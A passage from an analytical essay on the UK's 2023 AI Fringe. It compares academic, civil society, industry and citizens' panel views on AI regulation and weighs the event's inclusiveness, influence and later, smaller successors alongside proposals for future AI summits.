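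Responsible AI UK, with the Alan Turing Institute, compiled the academic chapter from roundtables, interviews, written submissions and contributions to the Fringe. The Ada Lovelace Institute edited the civil society chapter, which names six contributing organisations, including the Institute. Faculty edited the industry chapter, drawing on discussions among industry partners and what speakers had said at the Fringe. Connected by Data edited the panel's chapter.

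This arrangement made it easy to take part. A company could contribute without endorsing a campaigner's demands, and each sector chapter carries a disclaimer that its views do not belong to any particular organisation. But it also means nobody has to defend a given sentence. This problem is worst in the industry chapter, which names its editor but not the other companies that contributed, so readers cannot tell whether a position came from Google DeepMind, a bank or a start-up lobby.

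The chapters are also not fully independent of one another. Connected by Data, which organised the panel, also contributed to the civil society chapter, which quotes the panel's second recommendation to support its own case for public participation. Agreement between the panel and civil society chapters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and industry.

### Four views of regulation

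The paper leaves readers to compare its chapters. Regulation is the best subject to compare them on, because all four groups said a good deal about it.

| Group | What kind of rules | Regulators and enforcement | Who should shape the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | Laws for specific uses, backed by standards | A dedicated body to oversee how police buy and use AI | Technologists, industry and the affected public |
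| Civil society | Comprehensive new primary legislation | Well-funded regulators that can demand information and enforce decisions | The public and civil society, inside the institutions that decide |
| Industry | Context-specific, risk-based rules, building on existing frameworks | Regulators with the resources, skills and authority to write and enforce rules | Government in close partnership with industry |
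| People's Panel | Binding national and global regulation | Penalties for breaking the rules | Citizens and government, advised by experts and industry |

Civil society and industry both said that regulators need resources and powers. The panel focused on powers, and one member asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" The academics did not discuss regulators' budgets, but the body they proposed for police AI would also need money and authority.

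None of the groups wanted to leave companies to regulate themselves. Industry's reason was commercial. Firms trust each other enough to trade because the law limits how the other side can behave, and unclear rules on AI weaken that trust. The industry contributors asked regulators to take the lead so that companies would not have to guess at the rules, and they supported a right to redress for people affected by AI decisions. Civil society similarly wanted simple ways to complain to a regulator.

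Civil society and industry contributors disagreed over whether any of this required a new act of Parliament. Civil society contributors wanted primary legislation that would place legal duties on those who develop, deploy and use AI. They cited transport and medical devices as models, because companies in those sectors have to make the case that their products are safe. In the short term, they wanted the government to use the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament, to strengthen regulators. Industry contributors called the government's plan to extend existing frameworks "commendable" and broadly accepted its sector-by-sector approach, with some provision for uses that cut across sectors. They also warned against accidentally stifling innovation.

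Industry's approach would solve much of the problem if regulators already have adequate powers and lack only staff and expertise. But if a regulator cannot make a developer hand over information about a model, a bigger budget will not fix that, and Parliament has to act. The paper does not review existing regulators' powers to find out which is true, and an official would need that review before choosing between the two approaches.

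Two of the groups used "context-specific" to mean different things, so someone skimming the paper could easily think academia sided with industry. Marion Oswald, a law professor quoted in the academic chapter, recommended context-specific laws that would define how the justice system may use AI, which is compatible with the binding rules the panel wanted. The industry contributors used the term for an approach that existing regulators would develop with companies.

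The groups also disagreed about industry's role. Industry proposed that companies help develop the rules, whereas under the panel's second recommendation they would give evidence alongside scientists and campaigners. Both groups wanted the public to understand AI better, but industry suggested that informed users would let the government rely less on "one-size-fits-all" regulation, while the panel asked for both education and binding law.

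Civil society contributors also criticised the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up around the time of the summit to test advanced models and has since renamed the AI Security Institute. They called its proposed focus on frontier AI "too narrow" because it left out systems that were already affecting people, such as the tools the government had just introduced to advise policymakers and to give the public advice on pensions and tax. As with the summit, a narrow focus makes sense only if other bodies can deal with the rest.

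Their other criticism is harder to answer because it also applies to frontier models. They feared that the institute would study models such as GPT-4 only in the laboratory, although many risks arise only once a hospital, government department or social media platform uses a model. They wanted the institute to examine products in those settings and to look at AI's effects on work.

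## How well the AI Fringe worked and what later summits did

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the AI Fringe. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for one of the People's Panel, but both the institute and Milltown Partners sat on the panel's advisory group. Nearly everyone who has written about the Fringe took some part in it, so their accounts need checking on four points: whether new people took part, whether the programme covered what the summit left out, whether any of it reached policymakers, and whether it lasted.

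### Who was new

In the foreword to the Perspectives paper, the organisers wrote that the AI Fringe had "succeeded in bringing diverse views together". Contributors to the industry chapter took the event's "success" as a sign that different parts of society want to discuss AI. The organisers were judging their own event, and Faculty, which edited the industry chapter, was a sponsor. Without attendance figures, a reader can't tell whether the audience was made up of newcomers or people who already worked on AI policy.

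Open Future, a European think tank, was less impressed, and in April 2024 described the Fringe as an attempt to make a closed summit more inclusive that "ended up inviting mostly businesses and nonprofits". This is the closest thing to outside criticism that has come to light, but it comes from an account of a talk by Tim Davies, whose panel was supposed to fix the problem. The criticism fits the speakers better than the audience, since anyone could register for a free ticket, though people who don't follow AI policy were unlikely to hear about the tickets within a month.

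The 11 panel members are the clearest example of the AI Fringe involving new people. Connected by Data organised the panel, with money from the Mozilla Foundation, KCESP and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. Milltown helped by welcoming the idea, but an organiser who copied only Milltown's part of the week would not have had a panel.

Some people at the events doubted that the panel's members belonged there. Janet Wiegold told Connected by Data that someone at one session had suggested ordinary citizens can't understand AI. She expected the panel to "come up against this all the time", but said members could still ask what a technology was worth and whether society wanted it. Richard Milne, KCESP's deputy director, said people who listen to such discussions are often surprised by how insightful the public's questions are.

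### Subjects the summit left out

The Fringe did better in the range of subjects it covered, and its programme is evidence of this. Researchers at the London School of Economics pointed out that children were not mentioned at the summit. Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie Leads AI Fringe Event* describes how the Octagon meeting put children's rights and inequality on the agenda. Sessions at the library covered jobs, elections, competition and the creative industries.

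The contrast with Bletchley was less sharp than the open letter implied. Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the letter, noted in its digest two weeks later that the Bletchley Declaration recognises many existing uses and harms of AI before discussing frontier AI. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, gave a speech in London the week of the summit urging attention to near-term risks.

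A workshop on the Tuesday gives some idea of what the Fringe itself left out. *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023) describes a 45-minute session at the AI and Society Forum where participants designed their own agendas for Bletchley. They started from 12 challenges identified by a House of Commons committee and a few added by Connected by Data, and complained that the list was about things and not people. They chose to develop summits on people power, equity, democracy, economic growth and regulatory capture, which is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The equity group wanted computing power to become a basic utility, and the democracy group wanted a non-military "NATO for AI".

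The Fringe had sessions on democracy, inequality and public involvement. None of the library sessions on Connected by Data's list was about regulatory capture, though speakers may well have raised it. Such a session would have been awkward to organise because Google DeepMind and Accenture were among the partners. The workshop's participants were mostly critics of the summit who had chosen to come, so their agendas reflect campaigners' views but are a poor guide to what the public wanted.

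The People's Panel is a better guide, since a lottery picked its members. On the Friday morning they reviewed how well the Fringe and the summit had represented the public's concerns, and Davies published their two lists that day. They were glad to hear:

- a focus on creative industries, education, jobs and elections;
- the Bletchley Declaration's recognition that AI safety matters, and comparisons with safety in fields such as nuclear power and aviation;
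- an emphasis on governance and the need for regulation;
- discussion of the politics of AI, including the view that not everyone thinks it is a good idea.

They wanted to hear more about:

- AI and climate, treated in a meaningful way;
- the power that technologists hold, and who ought to have it;
- current harms, particularly through social media;
- practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction;
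- how to involve citizens and have democracy at all levels.

Climate and public involvement are on the second list even though each had a session on the Wednesday. The climate conversation lasted about half an hour and evidently left members wanting a fuller treatment. Power may be on the list because the members arrived on Tuesday and missed Monday's discussion of privilege and inequality.

The request about weapons of mass destruction is much closer to Rishi Sunak's agenda than to the open letter's. But members wanted more on everyday harms as well as catastrophe, so they did not fully support either side in the argument over the summit's focus.

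### Whether anything reached decision-makers

Decision-makers took part in the Fringe. A cabinet minister opened the week, four regulators shared a panel, and Matt Clifford and the government's chief scientific adviser spoke on the last day. The DRCF, the regulators' joint forum, wrote afterwards that the agenda had "enabled conversations across government, industry, academia, civil society and the media", but did not mention anything the regulators would do differently as a result.

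The organisers came closest to claiming an effect on policy in the foreword to the Perspectives paper. They found it "encouraging" that the government's newly published response to the consultation on its AI white paper reflected some of the issues raised at the Fringe. Their examples were bias and discrimination, privacy and data protection, and skills and training.

This does not show that the Fringe had influence. The government had already named bias and discrimination as harms in its introduction to the summit, five weeks before the Fringe opened, and anyone writing about AI regulation in 2023 would have covered all three subjects. The organisers wrote only that the issues were "reflected", and did not say that the Fringe was the reason. Better evidence would be an official citing a session, or a proposal that was first made at the library and later appeared in policy. No example of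 either has been found.

The panel's recommendations should be easier to trace because some are unusual. Two weeks after the Fringe, Davies could point to one outside reference to the panel, in the environmental group Global Action Plan's write-up of its own event on AI and climate, and he asked readers to send him others. The following March, Connected by Data, which had good reason to announce any success, still listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously as one of the challenges ahead.

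The form of the Fringe's written results probably made them less useful to policymakers. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, Gina Neff, Anna Thomas and the MP Chloe Smith agreed in the green room on the Thursday that policymakers need "clear, brief policy steers". The Perspectives paper came out nearly four months later and sets out four separate views in 30 pages. An official with time to study the subject could learn a lot from it, but it was no use to anyone drafting a position during the summit.

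### Press coverage

The Fringe got little attention from newspapers. Connected by Data's digest of 16 November collects dozens of articles about the summit, but none of the headlines is about the Fringe. Journalists did attend. The Financial Times and MIT Technology Review supplied people to chair sessions, and Neff gave an interview there to the Swedish public broadcaster SVT about AI's existing risks and opportunities. Computer Weekly wrote about the People's Panel. Otherwise reporters mostly covered the politicians, and then Sunak's on-stage interview with Elon Musk.

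The open letter did better in the press. The Financial Times covered it first, and Connected by Data, a coordinator of the letter and so not a neutral judge, was pleased to see its arguments "across lots of Summit media coverage". A letter costs very little compared with five days at the British Library, so an organiser who mainly wants press attention for excluded groups would probably do better to write one.

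One audience member, Bergson, reviewed Friday's session on creativity for a news site about photo archives. He called both parts "valuable" but left wondering whether new AI tools would put an end to copyright.

### Whether a fringe can stand in for inclusion

The most serious objection to an event like the Fringe is that it can replace what people were asking for, a place at the summit itself. A government can point to a lively public debate elsewhere and leave its guest list unchanged, while campaigners spend the week on panels that do not affect the agreement. Donelan's speech gives this objection some support. So does the Perspectives paper, in which civil society contributors wrote, months after the Fringe, that there was "currently an absence of public and civil society voices in AI policy decision-making".

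The signatories were complaining about which people the government chose as well as how many it invited. The usual reply is that a summit has limited room. That is a reason to restrict numbers, since ten thousand people can't have a discussion the way a hundred can, but it doesn't explain the choice of guests.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, is a useful comparison because it had plenty of room for participants. According to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), it recorded 600,000 participants and was the first summit in the series that was not invitation-only. Yet Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, noted that civil society organisations were missing from the main discussions on a day when the heads of large technology companies attended. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which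 the organisers scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

The Fringe probably did not reduce the number of campaigners invited to Bletchley in 2023, since there is no sign that the government would have invited more without it. It is more likely to have done harm by making their exclusion look less serious than it was.

### The smaller Fringes of 2024 and 2026

The AI Fringe returned on 5 June 2024, after the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the UK co-hosted. Smith (2024), in *AI Fringe 2024*, describes a half-day event with two panels, one on progress in AI safety over the previous year and one on making AI responsible and trustworthy, followed by an address about the coming summit in France. Her list of the Fringe's goals no longer mentions historically underrepresented communities. She may have just shortened the list, but two panels could not have done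 much toward that goal.

The event was again at the British Library, with speakers from Britain, South Korea and France, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024). Neff and Resham Kotecha of the Open Data Institute, who had both taken part in the first Fringe seven months earlier, joined the second panel with the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones and Polly Curtis, the chief executive of the think tank Demos. Neff complained that civil society and issues from the global south had been lacking at Bletchley. She argued that when a technology enters an industry, "the best thing you can do is speak to the people on the frontlines".

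By 2026 the event had shrunk to a single evening. Milltown Partners and techUK invited people to drinks and a panel on the Delhi summit, with speakers from civil society, industry, academia and the UK government who had attended it. The slogan in 2023 had been "AI for everyone", whereas the 2026 invitation offered a chance to meet "fellow leaders shaping the future of AI policy and practice".

The name and the mix of sectors have lasted, but the attempt to reach a wider public has mostly gone. Both later events took place after the summits they discussed, which made them cheaper and easier to plan but meant they could not affect the summits. It is unclear whether Milltown organised anything for the Paris summit in 2025.

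Milltown has not explained why the later events were so much smaller, but lack of money is an obvious possibility. In the Perspectives paper, civil society contributors wrote that the Fringe had shown off "fantastic work" but that "much of it is resourced through good will". They were asking the government to fund organisations like their own, so they had a reason to stress this. But the People's Panel supports their claim, since by February 2024 Connected by Data was appealing for someone to sponsor the panel's work.

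### Side events at Paris and Delhi

France brought some of this activity inside the official summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how the Paris summit had affiliated events and set up open working groups between summits. It presents this as one way to involve companies, technical experts and civil society. A working group that meets beforehand can at least send proposals to the people writing the agenda, which a panel held during the summit cannot do. The memo came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, so it can't show whether any proposals reached the agenda. It also warns that parallel groups take a lot of resources and may work in isolation from one another.

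Independent events were becoming more established at the Delhi summit. Alanoca and Okolo argue that as official summits narrow their focus, side events have become more formal spaces for people who work on AI ethics and safety, especially those the main agenda leaves out. Their examples include the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS) and AI Safety Connect, but they do not mention the AI Fringe.

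They don't treat side events as a solution, either. For the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they want civil society to help design the official agenda. They also want dates that suit people from different parts of the world (Delhi's clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan) and help with visa and travel costs, the barrier Linda Bonyo raised on the Fringe's first day.

### The two-track proposal

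The Oxford Martin memo proposes splitting the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, roughly what the Bletchley summit called frontier AI. Its members would be a core group of countries that meet criteria such as having leading AI developers under their jurisdiction. The memo suggests 16 possible members, including the European Union, and would add the leading AI companies, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would bring together a wider range of participants to explore how advanced AI could serve the public interest.

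| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | Public benefits and wider effects on society |
| Who takes part | Core countries and leading AI companies | A broader set of countries, invited by the host or proposed by Track 1's steering committee |
| Who sets the agenda | A committee of Track 1 countries | The host country |
| Political declarations | The main focus of effort | Other results possible |

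The memo does not mention the AI Fringe, although one of its main authors, Henry de Zoete, led the UK government's work on the Bletchley summit. Track 2 is mainly for including more countries and is not an official version of the Fringe. The memo calls civil society's perspectives "essential" but gives civil society no defined place in either track, whereas AI companies have one in Track 1. Two of the 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, though the memo notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. The open letter's signatories would find this arrangement familiar, since it includes developers in the main discussions and leaves most other people to separate ones.

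The case for a small, narrowly focused summit is that no other international forum concentrates on the most capable systems, and that a smaller group is more likely to reach an agreement. If the summit covered every subject, governments might spend the time on old arguments about social media. Campaigners would reply that the people affected by a technology should help decide which questions are urgent.

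A 2026 update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues), renews the proposal, partly so that wider public involvement does not crowd out work on governing frontier AI. The worry is reasonable, since Alanoca and Okolo, who approach the summits very differently, also saw Paris and Delhi move away from governance and safety towards promoting innovation and national AI companies. However, they blame corporate influence, not too much public participation. If they are right, a separate track for the leading countries and companies would protect work on frontier AI governance without addressing the cause of the shift.

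Another possibility is to give the public its own track. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes a submission to the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for July 2026. The submission called for a commitment to build public participation into the structure of AI governance, on the grounds that decisions about AI will otherwise lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. The proposal would link citizens' discussions to the official process, whereas in 2023 Davies had asked citizens to review a summit from outside.

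It is also the closest thing the Fringe has to a successor, and it came from the panel rather than the week of talks. No known later review by an outsider calls the Fringe a model. The praise comes from people who took part, and the panel's organisers want other summits to copy the deliberative review.

Public participation in AI is still limited in Britain. In 2025, citizens advising Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* wrote that less than 25% of the population feel that decisions about AI represent their views and values. These citizens were campaigning for a bigger public role, and some of the rest of the population may have had no opinion.
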